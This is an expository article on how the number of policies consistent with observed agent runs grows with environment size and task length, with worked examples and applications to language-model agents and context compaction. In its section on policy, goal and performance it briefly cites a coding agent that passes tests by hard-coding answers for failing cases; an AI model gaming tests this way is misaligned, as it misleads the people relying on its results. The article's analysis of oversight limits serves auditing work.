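# How the number of policies compatible with observed behaviour grows with task length and environment size

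## What is a policy, and when does it fit a set of observed runs?

In the theory of sequential decision-making, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation in which an agent has a choice. Observers rarely have the rule itself, only runs, which are records of situations the agent met and what it did in them. Runs contain no information about situations the agent never met, so many policies usually fit the same runs. The number of such policies depends on how many situations the environment contains, how long the task is and what share of the situations the runs reached. This now matters in practice for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks one action at a time, because people often infer an agent's overall strategy from a small sample of its runs.

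The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting distribution, and rewards. The rewards are not needed for counting policies. A state describes the environment in enough detail that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of what happens next.

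### Three rooms and two actions

For example, an agent might move between a hall, a study and a cellar. Every room has a left door and a right door, and the agent's only actions are choosing one or the other. From the hall, the left door leads to the study and the right door to the cellar. From the study, the left door leads to the cellar and the right door back to the hall. From the cellar, both doors lead to the hall.

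An observer records one run. The agent starts in the hall and goes left, goes right in the study, and goes left again in the hall, where the recording stops. The run has a horizon of three, since the horizon (H) is the number of decisions in a run. (Some benchmarks measure the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it, which is a different quantity.)

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent never randomises and that its choice depends only on its current room. A policy is then a list with one door for each room, and there are 2^3 = 8 such lists.

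| Policy | Hall | Study | Cellar | Fits the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | no, wrong in the study |
| 2 | left | left | right | no, wrong in the study |
| 3 | left | right | left | yes |
| 4 | left | right | right | yes |
| 5 | right | left | left | no, wrong in the hall |
| 6 | right | left | right | no, wrong in the hall |
| 7 | right | right | left | no, wrong in the hall |
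| 8 | right | right | right | no, wrong in the hall |

The first decision removes four policies and the second removes two more. The third removes none, because the observer already knew what the agent does in the hall. Policies 3 and 4 remain, and they differ only in the cellar, which the agent did not enter. These two form the compatible set, which contains every policy in the class under consideration that agrees with all the observed choices.

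Whether any policy fits the runs depends on the class under consideration. If the agent had gone right on its second visit to the hall, none of the eight policies would fit. The observer would then know that the class was too narrow, because the agent either randomises or responds to something besides the room. Every count of compatible policies depends on the assumption that the class contains the true policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call this assumption "realizability" in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a study of learning from demonstrations.

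The count also assumes that the observer sees the actions. If the record listed only rooms, a visit to the cellar would not show which door the agent chose there, since both doors lead to the hall.

### Decision points and the general count

A decision point is a situation in which the agent must choose, described by everything its policy may depend on, so different policy classes have different decision points. Grand-Clément sets out a nested series of these classes. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, as in the table. A Markovian policy may also depend on the step number, and a history-dependent policy may depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, which creates far more decision points.

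The number of policies that fit a run can vary greatly with the class of policies considered. If the three-room agent's choices can depend on the step number as well as the room, there are nine decision points over three steps and 2^9 = 512 deterministic policies. The run visited three of the nine points (the hall at step one, the study at step two, the hall at step three), so 2^6 = 64 policies fit it, compared with two when choices depend only on the room. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) gives the total number of policies in this class as the product of the numbers of actions available in each state, raised to the power of the number of decision steps. The paper also treats policies as equivalent when they differ only at state-and-step pairs that the agent cannot reach while following them. By that standard, all 64 are equivalent for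 an agent that always starts in the hall, because each would reproduce the recorded run every time. The agent's behaviour under them would differ only if it started elsewhere or something diverted it.

For the general formula, let D be the number of decision points and A the number of actions at each. A deterministic policy picks one of A actions D times over, so an unrestricted class contains A^D policies. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* and later work state this count for stationary policies, where D equals the number of states S: *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) writes it as k^n for n states and k actions. Now suppose the observer has N runs, which between them visit V distinct decision points. At each of those V points only the observed action is admissible. At each of the other D − V points all A actions remain admissible, and no choice at one point constrains the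 choice at another. The compatible set therefore contains

A^(D−V) policies.

In the three-room example that is 2^(3−2) = 2. If the number of actions varies from point to point, the count is the product of those numbers over the unvisited points. N and the total number of recorded decisions affect the count only through V.

The same set appears in the theory of imitation learning, where a program tries to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) define the set of all deterministic policies that match the expert at every state and step in the data. They note that these policies all have equal likelihood given the data, because the probability of a run does not depend on what a policy prescribes in places the run did not visit. For a deterministic agent, any reason to prefer one compatible policy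 over another therefore has to come from outside the runs.

### Why the logarithm is the better measure

Raw counts of policies soon become too large to mean much, and the proportion of policies that a run eliminates is misleading because it can be close to 1 while much of the agent's behaviour is still unknown. With 100 decision points and two actions at each, runs that visit 50 of the points reduce the number of compatible policies from 2^100 to 2^50. This eliminates all but about one in 10^15 of the original policies, but about 10^15 policies remain, and the agent's behaviour is unknown at half of its decision points.

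The remaining uncertainty about the policy, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies that fit the runs. With D decision points, V of them visited, and A actions at each, this equals (D − V) × log2 A. It falls by log2 A each time a run reaches a new decision point, which is one bit with two actions and two bits with four. Returning to an old point leaves it unchanged. In the three-room run, the uncertainty goes from three bits to two, then to one, and stays there. In the larger example, it falls from 100 bits to 50. The share of the bits that the runs have settled is V/D, the share of decision points visited at least once, which is called count coverage.

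These bits measure information in the strict sense only if the observer initially considers every policy in the class equally probable. An observer who already expected the agent to go left in the hall learns less than one bit from seeing it do so. The number of policies that fit the runs does not depend on what the observer expected.

### Agents that randomise

Many agents may act differently each time they reach the same decision point. A language model, for example, normally samples its output from a probability distribution over possible continuations. A randomising policy assigns probabilities to the actions at each decision point, and since probabilities vary continuously, there are infinitely many such policies. The earlier definition of compatibility also rules out few of them, because seeing the agent go left in the hall excludes only the policies that give "left" a probability of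 zero.

If the chance of going left in each of the three rooms can take one of eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%), there are 11^3 = 1,331 policies. The recorded run rules out never going left in the hall and always going left in the study, which leaves 10 × 10 × 11 = 1,100. The run removes about a sixth of these policies, whereas it cut the number of deterministic policies from eight to two.

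The observer can still compare likelihoods, the probabilities that different policies give to the record. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every room makes the agent's three choices with probability 1/8. A policy that always goes left in the hall and right in the study makes them with probability 1. Foster and colleagues show that the observer can make this comparison without knowing how the environment behaves. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for the starting state and each next state. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel in the comparison, leaving only the probabilities that each policy gives to the observed actions.

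Repeated visits to the same place add no information about a deterministic agent, but they are useful when the agent's choices can be random. Suppose a longer record shows ten decisions in the hall, and the agent goes left in nine of them. A policy that goes left with 90% probability makes that sequence about 40 times as probable as a policy that goes left or right with equal probability. The equal-probability policy is still possible, but much less plausible.

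Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, analyse an observer who gives each state its own unknown action probabilities and starts from a prior distribution over them. The updated distribution is a product of separate factors, one per state, and only actions taken in a state affect that state's factor. With a flat prior, seeing nine lefts and one right in the hall raises the predicted chance of left there to 10/12, but the prediction for the cellar, which the observed runs never visit, stays at one half. Šošić and colleagues consider this a defect because the model cannot generalise to places the expert did not visit. They address it by adding an assumption about the agent, that it follows the same local policy across groups of states.

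Randomising policies can still be counted, up to a chosen precision. Foster and colleagues use a covering number, which is the size of the smallest collection of policies that contains a close match for every policy in the class. Two policies are close if the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to any action is bounded by ε. For deterministic stationary policies, the logarithm of the count is at most S log A, as before. For randomising ones, it is roughly S × A × log(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Both expressions grow linearly with the number of states, so an unvisited state still adds its full share of uncertainty. When policies can randomise, however, a single visit to a state no longer removes that share.

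### Policy, goal and performance

Someone who asks what an agent is doing may want to know its policy, the goal or reasoning that produced that policy, or how well the agent performs. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others. The subject here is the policy.

Performance is the easiest of the three to measure, but different policies can perform equally well. If the three-room agent gets full marks for entering the study on its first move, four of the eight policies get full marks, and they differ in what they do in both of the other rooms. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), on auditing trained agents, notes more generally that policies with identical returns can act differently in the same states. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two coding agents that each make a program pass all its tests, one by writing in special answers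 for the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault. In their terms, a metric fails to identify a property of policies if two policies can get the same score but differ in that property. The compatible set is based on every observed choice, which gives more information than a score, but the set is still usually large.

Goals are harder, because neither a policy nor a goal determines the other. An agent that goes left in the hall may be seeking the study or avoiding the cellar, and even a complete description of its policy need not reveal which. In the other direction, Grand-Clément notes that a policy can be optimal from a given start without taking good actions in states it never visits from there. If the agent wants only to reach the study from the hall, any choice in the cellar is consistent with pursuing that goal perfectly.

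Inferring something about the environment from a policy requires further assumptions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out an exact case in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They assume that a deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that varies between states, and that all possible environments with n states and m actions are equally probable beforehand. Each of the m^n policies is then optimal in an equal share of the environments, so learning the policy conveys n log m bits about the environment, or three bits for three states and two actions. Without the assumption of optimality, the policy would not convey this information.

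For some purposes, knowing the policy is enough. Šošić and colleagues mention fault and fraud detection, where the aim is to notice when a system departs from its normal behaviour. A simple goal generally won't explain a faulty system's actions, since they can be arbitrarily far from optimal for any goal.

### Small samples of AI agents' runs

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers run an AI agent only once on each task and report the fraction of tasks it solved. Across the study's 60,000 runs from three models, that score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task the evaluator used. Some of the variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, traces such differences to particular decisions, such as which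 application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. Small differences in sampling at these points led the same model to take quite different actions afterward.

Both findings are about scores, and more runs of the same tasks would make the scores more stable. Those runs would narrow down the policy only to the extent that they reached new decision points or, because these agents randomise, sampled more actions at old ones. Developers also read individual runs to see how an agent works. Cherep and colleagues call this good practice but insufficient, arguing that a small sample is unreliable and that readers tend to find what they expect in it. Their position paper does not measure how often such readings go wrong. The counting argument gives a separate reason for caution, even for an unbiased reader, because two agents can behave identically in every sampled run and still have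 different policies.

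## How does the number of compatible policies grow with the size of the environment?

For stationary policies, D = S, so the number of compatible policies is A^(S−V). If the environment grows while the observed runs stay the same, V does not change, and each added state multiplies the count by A.

### The same runs in a larger grid

Suppose an agent on a 10 by 10 grid can move up, down, left or right from every cell, and stays where it is if the move would take it off the edge. The observed runs visit 40 of the 100 cells. In each of the other 60, the policy could prescribe any of the four actions, so 4^60 policies, or about 10^36, fit the runs.

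If the grid is instead 20 by 20 and the observer has the same runs, 360 cells are unvisited. The number of policies that fit those runs is then 4^360, or about 10^217.

| Grid | Cells | Unvisited | Count coverage | Remaining uncertainty | Compatible policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 9 | 82% | 18 bits | 262,144 |
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 60 | 40% | 120 bits | about 10^36 |
| 20 by 20 | 400 | 360 | 10% | 720 bits | about 10^217 |
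| 40 by 40 | 1,600 | 1,560 | 2.5% | 3,120 bits | about 10^939 |

Each extra cell adds two bits of uncertainty. The number of compatible policies grows exponentially because any choice in one cell can be combined with any choice in another.

Extra actions raise the count more slowly than extra states do. If the agent in the 20 by 20 grid could also move diagonally, it would have eight actions, and each unvisited cell would contribute three bits instead of two, raising the total from 720 bits to 1,080. Keeping four actions and doubling the number of cells to 800 would raise it to 1,520.

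The problem is easier than a count of 10^217 suggests, because one observation in each of the 360 remaining cells would reduce the count to a single policy. Learning a good policy from rewards is similar. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that known algorithms can find a near-best policy among the A^S candidates after a number of runs roughly proportional to H × S × A, for a given accuracy. The number of runs therefore grows with the number of states rather than the number of policies. That is manageable for a grid, at least if the runs can reach every cell.

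### The share eliminated and the number left

Seeing the agent act in one new state rules out every policy that would act differently there, which leaves 1/A of the policies, whatever the size of the environment. In any of the four grids, one visited cell eliminates 75% of the policies, and 40 visited cells eliminate all but about one in 10^24.

The surviving share is A^(−V), which does not depend on S. Reporting only the share eliminated would therefore give the same figure for the 7 by 7 grid, where 262,144 policies remain, and the 40 by 40 grid, where about 10^939 remain.

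The number of remaining policies depends only on how many states are unvisited. For fewer than 1,000 policies to remain, the runs can miss at most four cells, since 4^4 is 256 and 4^5 is 1,024. That means visiting at least 96% of the cells in the 10 by 10 grid and 99% in the 20 by 20 grid. So in a larger environment, the runs must cover a larger share of the cells to keep the number of remaining policies under the same limit.

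### Why state spaces grow exponentially

People usually describe an environment by its features rather than by listing its states. Each possible combination of feature values is a state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning methods, notes that k yes-or-no features produce 2^k states.

The survey's running example is an office robot that fetches coffee, handles mail and keeps a lab tidy. A simplified version might have three features: whether someone has asked for coffee, whether mail has arrived, and whether the lab is tidy. That gives eight states, and with two actions there are 2^8 = 256 policies. Adding a fourth feature, whether anyone is in the office, doubles the number of states to 16 and squares the number of policies to 65,536.

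Adding a feature squares the number of policies because a policy for the larger environment consists of two policies for the smaller one. The robot follows one when somebody is in the office and the other when nobody is, and each can be any of the 256. With k features and two actions, there are 2^(2^k) policies.

With ten features there are 1,024 states. If the runs visit 100 of them, 924 are unvisited, so 2^924 policies, or about 10^278, are compatible with the observed behaviour. Suppose the observer realises that the office was empty during every run, and that the robot can tell whether it is empty. This eleventh feature raises the number of states to 2,048, but the runs still cover only 100. The number of compatible policies rises to 2^1948, or about 10^586, and the robot's behaviour is unknown in all 1,024 states where someone is present. With 20 features there are more than a million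 states, and the number of compatible policies has over 315,000 digits.

Features with more than two values behave in the same way. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) treats both states and actions as lists of components. The number of state-action pairs grows geometrically with the length of either list, but the two lists affect the number of policies differently. If an action consists of m yes-or-no settings, there are 2^m actions and each unvisited state contributes m bits. Going from five settings to six adds a fifth to the uncertainty, whereas adding one state feature at least doubles it.

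*Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that describing an environment by its features can take exponentially less space than listing its states. The larger office has only ten features, but an unrestricted table of the robot's behaviour would need 1,024 rows.

All of this assumes that the robot's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Jia and colleagues give an example of a much smaller class, in which each policy takes the ordinary action everywhere except in one special state, where it takes the other action. With 1,024 states there are only 1,024 such policies. If the robot took the ordinary action in all 100 visited states, 924 policies would remain, compared with 2^924 in the unrestricted class. An observer would still need a good reason to assume such a restriction.

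### States that should not count

The formula overcounts if S includes states in which the agent never has a real choice. Noughts and crosses is a convenient example because people have counted its positions in several ways.

Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be empty or contain a nought or a cross, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 combinations. Most of these, such as a board with five crosses and no noughts, can never occur in a game. There are 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same position.

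The number of decision points for one player is smaller still. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine that learned the game using a matchbox for each position in which it might have to choose a move. It needed no boxes for positions where its opponent was to move, the game had ended, or only one square was left. Michie (1963) reports 287 "essentially distinct" positions that the opening player can meet, though people who build copies of the machine use 304 boxes.

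These corrections greatly reduce the number of policies. If a player could choose among nine moves in every position (an overestimate, since squares fill up), 19,683 positions would give about 10^18,782 policies, and 287 positions would give about 10^274.

The ninth move is forced, but a choice can also make no difference when several actions are available. The two policies left in the three-room example differ only in the cellar, where both doors lead to the hall, so an observer who cares only about where the agent goes has nothing left to find out. In the 10 by 10 grid, suppose 20 of the 60 unvisited cells lie behind a wall the agent cannot pass, and ten more contain a conveyor belt that carries the agent the same way whatever action it takes. Removing the walled-off cells lowers the count from about 10^36 to 10^24, and also removing the conveyor cells lowers it to 10^18. In a corner, two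 of the four moves leave the agent in place, so only three distinct effects remain.

Walled-off cells, which no policy can reach, differ from cells that this particular agent happens to avoid. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* is about finding efficient policies, and can ignore avoided cells because choices there cannot affect the agent's rewards. An observer who cannot rule out that something will divert the agent into those cells should remove only the walled-off ones.

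The corrections help more when the features constrain one another more tightly. Suppose a camera records the 20 by 20 grid as an image with one pixel per cell, black where the agent is and white elsewhere. There are 2^400 possible black-and-white images, or about 10^120, but only 400 of them have exactly one black pixel, so the correction removes the exponential growth entirely in this case.

In the board game Go, excluding illegal positions barely slows the growth in the number of positions as the board gets larger. Each of the 361 points on a full-size board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. Only 1.2% are legal, but that still leaves about 2 × 10^170, roughly as many arrangements as a board with four fewer points would have. The legal share falls from 49% on a 5 by 5 board to 23% on a 9 by 9 board, while the number of legal positions rises from about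 4 × 10^11 to 10^38.

### How the description of the state changes the count

Merging rotated positions is a riskier correction than removing impossible ones, because whether it is valid depends on the agent. It is exactly right for MENACE, because the machine's operator used the same box for a position and all its rotations and mirror images, so the machine could not treat them differently. A human player might well do so, for instance by favouring the top-left corner. For that player, merging the positions means assuming that the player treats similar states similarly.

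The observer's choice of what counts as a state can change the count greatly, even when the environment and the runs stay the same. In the 20 by 20 grid above, 40 cells were visited and 10^217 policies are compatible. If the observer assumes that the agent responds only to which 2 by 2 block it is in, there are 100 states. If the visited cells fall in 20 of those blocks, 80 are unvisited and about 10^48 policies fit. If the observer instead assumes that the agent responds to both its cell and which of four directions it is facing, there are 1,600 states. If the agent faced only one way in each visited cell, about 10^939 policies fit, as many as in the 40 by 40 grid. Count coverage is 20% with blocks, 10% with cells, and 2.5% with cells and directions. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the observer also specifies what counts as a state.

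A state can be described only so coarsely, because the description must still be enough to predict the effects of actions. Some versions of Go forbid any move that recreates an earlier position. Under that rule, the current board alone does not determine which moves are legal, so a state must also include the earlier positions, and the number of states depends on how long games last.

No similar rule limits how detailed a description can be, because an observer can always add more. When counting policies, it is useful to include only the details the agent can respond to. Suppose the grid contains a lamp that switches on and off without affecting movement. Movement can be predicted without recording the lamp, but an agent with a camera might still turn left whenever it is lit. An agent without a light sensor could do this only if it detected something else that varied with the lamp.

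An observer can learn from runs that a description is too coarse, but never that it is too fine. If a deterministic agent goes up from one cell of a block and left from another, no policy based on blocks alone fits, and the observer has to split the block. But whenever a policy based on blocks fits, so does a policy based on cells, because the cell policy can prescribe the same action in all four cells of each block.

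Engineers who check software for errors have a related problem, because even a small program can have an enormous number of states. One of their standard techniques starts with coarse groups of states and splits a group when the simplified model produces an error that the real program could not. An observer of the grid could do the same, splitting a block only when the agent acts differently in different cells of it. This would give a much lower count than treating every cell separately, but the agent might still act differently in a cell that the runs have not visited, even if they have visited other cells in the same block.

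## How does the number grow as tasks get longer?

When a task gets longer but the environment stays the same, the number of policies that fit a fixed number of runs may fall, grow exponentially, or grow faster still, by a wide margin. Which of these happens depends on whether the agent's choices can respond to the current state alone, the state and the step number, or everything that has happened in the run.

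### Policies that respond only to the state

For a stationary policy, D = S no matter how long the agent acts. Extra steps can raise V but not S, so the count A^(S−V) either falls or stays the same. In the 10 by 10 grid, 4^60 policies were compatible with runs that visited 40 cells. If the same runs had continued into 20 new cells, only 4^40 would have been compatible.

Longer runs do not always reach new states. The three-room agent goes left from the hall to the study and then right, back to the hall. If its policy is stationary, it will repeat this loop forever, so a recording of 1,000 steps leaves the same two policies possible as a recording of three. This happens to any agent with a deterministic stationary policy in a deterministic environment, because the run starts repeating as soon as the agent re-enters a state.

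The longer recording is still a better test of whether the policy is stationary, because a single right turn among its 500 decisions in the hall would rule out a stationary policy.

### Policies that also respond to the step number

An agent with a deadline may have good reason to act differently near the end. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) note that if the agent can see the state and the task never ends, at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step. For a task with a fixed number of steps, they give the agent a separate rule for each step.

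If every state can occur at every step, there are D = SH decision points. A run is in only one state at a time, so N runs can visit at most N of the S states at each step, and at most NH decision points in total. When S is greater than N, at least (S − N)H decision points remain unvisited, so at least A^((S−N)H) policies fit the runs.

With 100 states, ten runs and four actions, at least 90 states are unvisited at each step. Each added step therefore multiplies the number of compatible policies by at least 4^90, or about 10^54. At least 10^541 policies are compatible with the runs after ten steps, and at least 10^1,083 after twenty. Each step adds 200 bits of uncertainty about the policy, and the ten runs can remove at most 20 of them. Count coverage can't exceed 10%, however long the runs are. Visiting every decision point would take at least 100 runs, and 100 would be enough only if each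 run were in a different state at every step.

The bound is too high if some states cannot occur at some steps. In the three-room example, 64 policies fit the agent's run if we count all nine combinations of room and step. But an agent that starts in the hall must be there at step one, and it can't be in the hall at step two or the study at step three. That leaves five combinations. The run visited three of them, so only four policies fit.

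### Policies that respond to the whole history

An agent that cannot see the full state may need to remember what it has observed. In a standard test problem, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the other side 15% of the time. Hearing the tiger on the left three times in a row is a better reason to open the right door than hearing it there once.

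Oliehoek and colleagues count the policies available to such an agent. Let O be the number of possible observations after each action. At the first decision nothing has happened yet, so there is one possible history. Each step then adds one of A actions and one of O observations, which multiplies the number of histories by AO. Over H decisions, the total is

1 + AO + (AO)^2 + … + (AO)^(H−1) = ((AO)^H − 1) / (AO − 1).

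Each history is a decision point with A possible choices, so the number of deterministic policies is

A^[((AO)^H − 1) / (AO − 1)].

The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of decisions, H, because the exponent is the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with H. For three decisions in the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, there are 43 histories and 3^43 policies, or about 3 × 10^20.

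Many of these policies produce identical behaviour. If a policy starts by listening, it makes no difference what it prescribes after starting by opening a door. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, a deterministic agent can work out its own past actions from its observations, so a list of choices for each observation history is enough. This reduces the number of decision points to

1 + O + O^2 + … + O^(H−1) = (O^H − 1) / (O − 1)

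when O is at least two. In the tiger problem, it reduces 43 decision points to seven and leaves 3^7 = 2,187 policies. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give a smaller case with two actions, two observations and two decisions, where there are eight policies. The first formula gives 32, because it counts each of the eight four times.

The growth is still doubly exponential. A policy for k + 1 decisions consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a complete policy for the remaining k decisions. With A actions and O observations, if there are Q policies for k decisions, there are A × Q^O for k + 1. With two actions and two observations, the numbers are 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and about 2.1 billion. Here, each added decision squares the number of policies and then doubles it, which is a slightly larger effect than adding a yes-or-no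 feature had on the office robot's policies.

The smaller count is correct only for an agent that never randomises and always carries out its own choices. A randomising agent can take different actions after the same observations, so each decision point must still include its past actions. The same is true if a fault or another person can replace one of the agent's actions.

### Ten runs of a longer task

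An observer has ten runs of a deterministic agent with two actions and two possible observations after each decision. All ten runs share the first decision point. If they are spread over as many observation histories as possible, they visit both histories at the second decision, all four at the third and all eight at the fourth. The fifth decision has 16 possible histories, and ten runs can visit at most ten of them.

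For H = 5, the runs therefore visit at most 25 of the 31 decision points. At least six remain unvisited, so at least 2^6 = 64 policies fit the observed behaviour. Beyond H = 5, each added decision has twice as many possible histories as the one before, but the runs can still visit at most ten of them.

| Decisions per run | Decision points | Most that ten runs can visit | Fewest left open | Fewest compatible policies |
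|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 25 | 6 | 64 |
| 6 | 63 | 35 | 28 | about 268 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | 75 | 948 | about 10^285 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 175 | 1,048,400 | about 10^315,600 |

The highest possible count coverage falls from 100% at four decisions to 81% at five, 7% at ten and less than 0.02% at twenty. Visiting every history at the last decision takes at least 16 runs for a task of five decisions, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty.

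Observations constrain the policy even less if the agent can randomise. Once decision points include its past actions, there are 349,525 of them over ten decisions, and ten runs can visit at most 85. Each visit gives only one sample of what the agent might do there.

All of these figures assume that every sequence of observations can occur. If the environment rules some out, there are fewer decision points. The figures also assume that the policy can make a separate choice for every history, even similar ones. An agent in the tiger problem might consider only how many sounds came from each side since a door was last opened, and treat left-then-right the same as right-then-left, but the runs alone do not establish that it will.

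### Policies with limited memory

Some agents can respond only to recent events. Researchers have studied this case closely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers the last n rounds can have 4^n different memories. A rule assigns one of two moves to each memory, which gives 2^(4^n) deterministic rules. This count leaves aside the opening moves, which the player makes before there are n rounds to remember.

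A memory of one round gives 16 rules (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*), two rounds give 65,536, and three give about 1.8 × 10^19. Each extra round of memory raises the number to the fourth power.

Glynatsi and colleagues ignore opening moves because they usually have no lasting effect in an endless game. But opening moves can be a large part of the policy when an observer sees only short runs. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) includes them when counting rules that respond only to the opponent's moves. With a memory of three rounds, a rule needs one choice for the first round, two for the second, four for the third and eight for all later rounds. That makes 15 choices and 2^15 = 32,768 rules, compared with 256 if the opening is left out.

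The table above also gives 15 decision points for a task of four decisions. The numbers match because a player who remembers three rounds has not forgotten anything by the fourth. In the fifth round, a player who remembers everything has 16 new decision points, while a player who remembers only three rounds has none, because the eight possible memories are the same as before. Over 20 rounds, the player who remembers everything has more than a million decision points, and the player who remembers three rounds still has 15.

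An agent with limited memory therefore resembles a stationary agent whose state is the content of its memory. Once a run is longer than the memory, extra rounds can only reduce the number of compatible policies. That number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the memory, rather than the length of the task.

The amount an agent has to remember can be a poor guide to its number of decision points. Glynatsi and colleagues describe players who respond only to how often the opponent cooperated in the last n rounds. For n = 10, such a player responds to only 11 possible totals, but it must remember which of 1,024 possible sequences occurred so that it knows which move to drop from the total each round. By contrast, a player who cooperates until the opponent first defects, and never again after that, needs only one bit of memory. But no fixed number of the opponent's recent moves is enough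 to reproduce this behaviour, because the defection could have happened long ago.

### Fixed sequences of actions

Some authors use "policy" to mean a list of actions fixed in advance. With A actions available at each step, there are A^H such lists for H steps. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way in discussing active inference, a theory of how brains perceive and act. It describes this exponential growth as a major obstacle to planning far ahead.

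The number of fixed action sequences grows much more slowly than the number of policies that respond to observations. With two actions and ten decisions, there are 1,024 action sequences, compared with 2^1023 policies when each action can be followed by two possible observations. One full run is enough to identify a fixed sequence, because the agent would take the same actions whatever it saw.

When observations carry no information, a history-dependent policy reduces to an action sequence. There is only one possible observation history at each decision, so D = H and the number of policies is A^H. The same is true of a deterministic agent in a fully predictable environment if it always starts from the same place. Even if the agent could respond to different observations, it receives the same ones in every run, so an observer who sees one run knows what it will do in every later run of that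 task.

### The context of a language-model agent

A language model continues a text by adding tokens, each a word or piece of a word. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting its output trigger actions, such as running a command, and adding the results to the text. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model usually receives all earlier observations and actions, called the context, each time it chooses an action.

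Such an agent's decision point is its whole context, so its policy is history-dependent. Two coding agents might have the same file open and the same test failing, but be at different decision points because one has already tried a repair that didn't work. This difference often affects what they should do. *AMBER* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, notes that the current page doesn't show which parts of a task are complete or which actions have already failed.

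The number of possible contexts quickly becomes enormous. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, test coding agents that can take up to 250 turns on a task. If there were only two possible observations after each turn, a full-length task would have about 10^75 observation histories, and ten runs could visit fewer than 2,500 of them. The outputs of real commands vary far more than that. These agents also sample their actions, so their own earlier actions multiply the number further. (The number of policies a real model could follow is smaller than these figures suggest, because a network of finite size cannot represent every possible table of choices.)

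The number of contexts eventually stops growing, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens as a system with roughly T^K states. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. The model then behaves like the game player with a limited memory, and lengthening the task adds no more decision points.

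In practice this limit is too high to help an observer. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of combinations of a context and a next token at about 10^9,632. The model's training text contained only about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

Most of those contexts are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones by replacing T, for every token after the first, with b, the much smaller number of tokens that could sensibly come next. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 2,000 tokens give about 10^9,398 possible contexts. If b is ten, about 10^2,004 of them are plausible, and that number still grows tenfold with each extra token in the window.

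### What summaries change

Developers often summarise an agent's history before it fills the context window, which is called compaction. Anthropic's developer guide, *Compaction*, recommends doing this automatically for long conversations and agent tasks. Agents tested in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can also use automatic compaction. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, these agents summarise by default when their context reaches 90% of the window.

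In Li and colleagues' system, the model writes a summary, then continues from that summary and, normally, its last two turns. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the summary is then the agent's only record of the earlier steps and the starting material for the next summary. Two histories that lead to the same summary and recent turns become a single decision point, even if they began differently.

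This can greatly reduce the count. Suppose the agent in the ten-run example keeps every observation for its first five decisions, then replaces all five with one of four possible summaries. It has 31 decision points before the summary and 31 for each of the four summaries afterwards, which makes 155 in total instead of 1,023. Ten runs of ten decisions can visit at most 67 of them. That leaves at least 88 unvisited, so at least 2^88 policies fit, or about 10^26, compared with 10^285 before. If the agent keeps reusing the same four summaries every five decisions, and can't otherwise tell how far it has got, the number of decision points stays at 155 however long the task is.

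Real summaries are much less restrictive. A summary of several hundred words can take an astronomical number of forms, and a small difference between two histories may change its wording. The agent can also keep information outside the summary. Inspect has an option that warns the model to save important material to a separate memory before compaction, and the agent can read it later. A detail dropped from the context may therefore still affect what the agent does.

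An observer can count the merged histories only if they know how the agent summarises. Chittepu and colleagues replace the history with a small set of records that a deterministic program updates after every step. Anyone can read the program and work out which histories it treats as the same. OpenAI's documentation, by contrast, describes compacted material that is encrypted and not meant to be human-interpretable. An observer with the complete record of such a run may therefore not know what information the model could still respond to.

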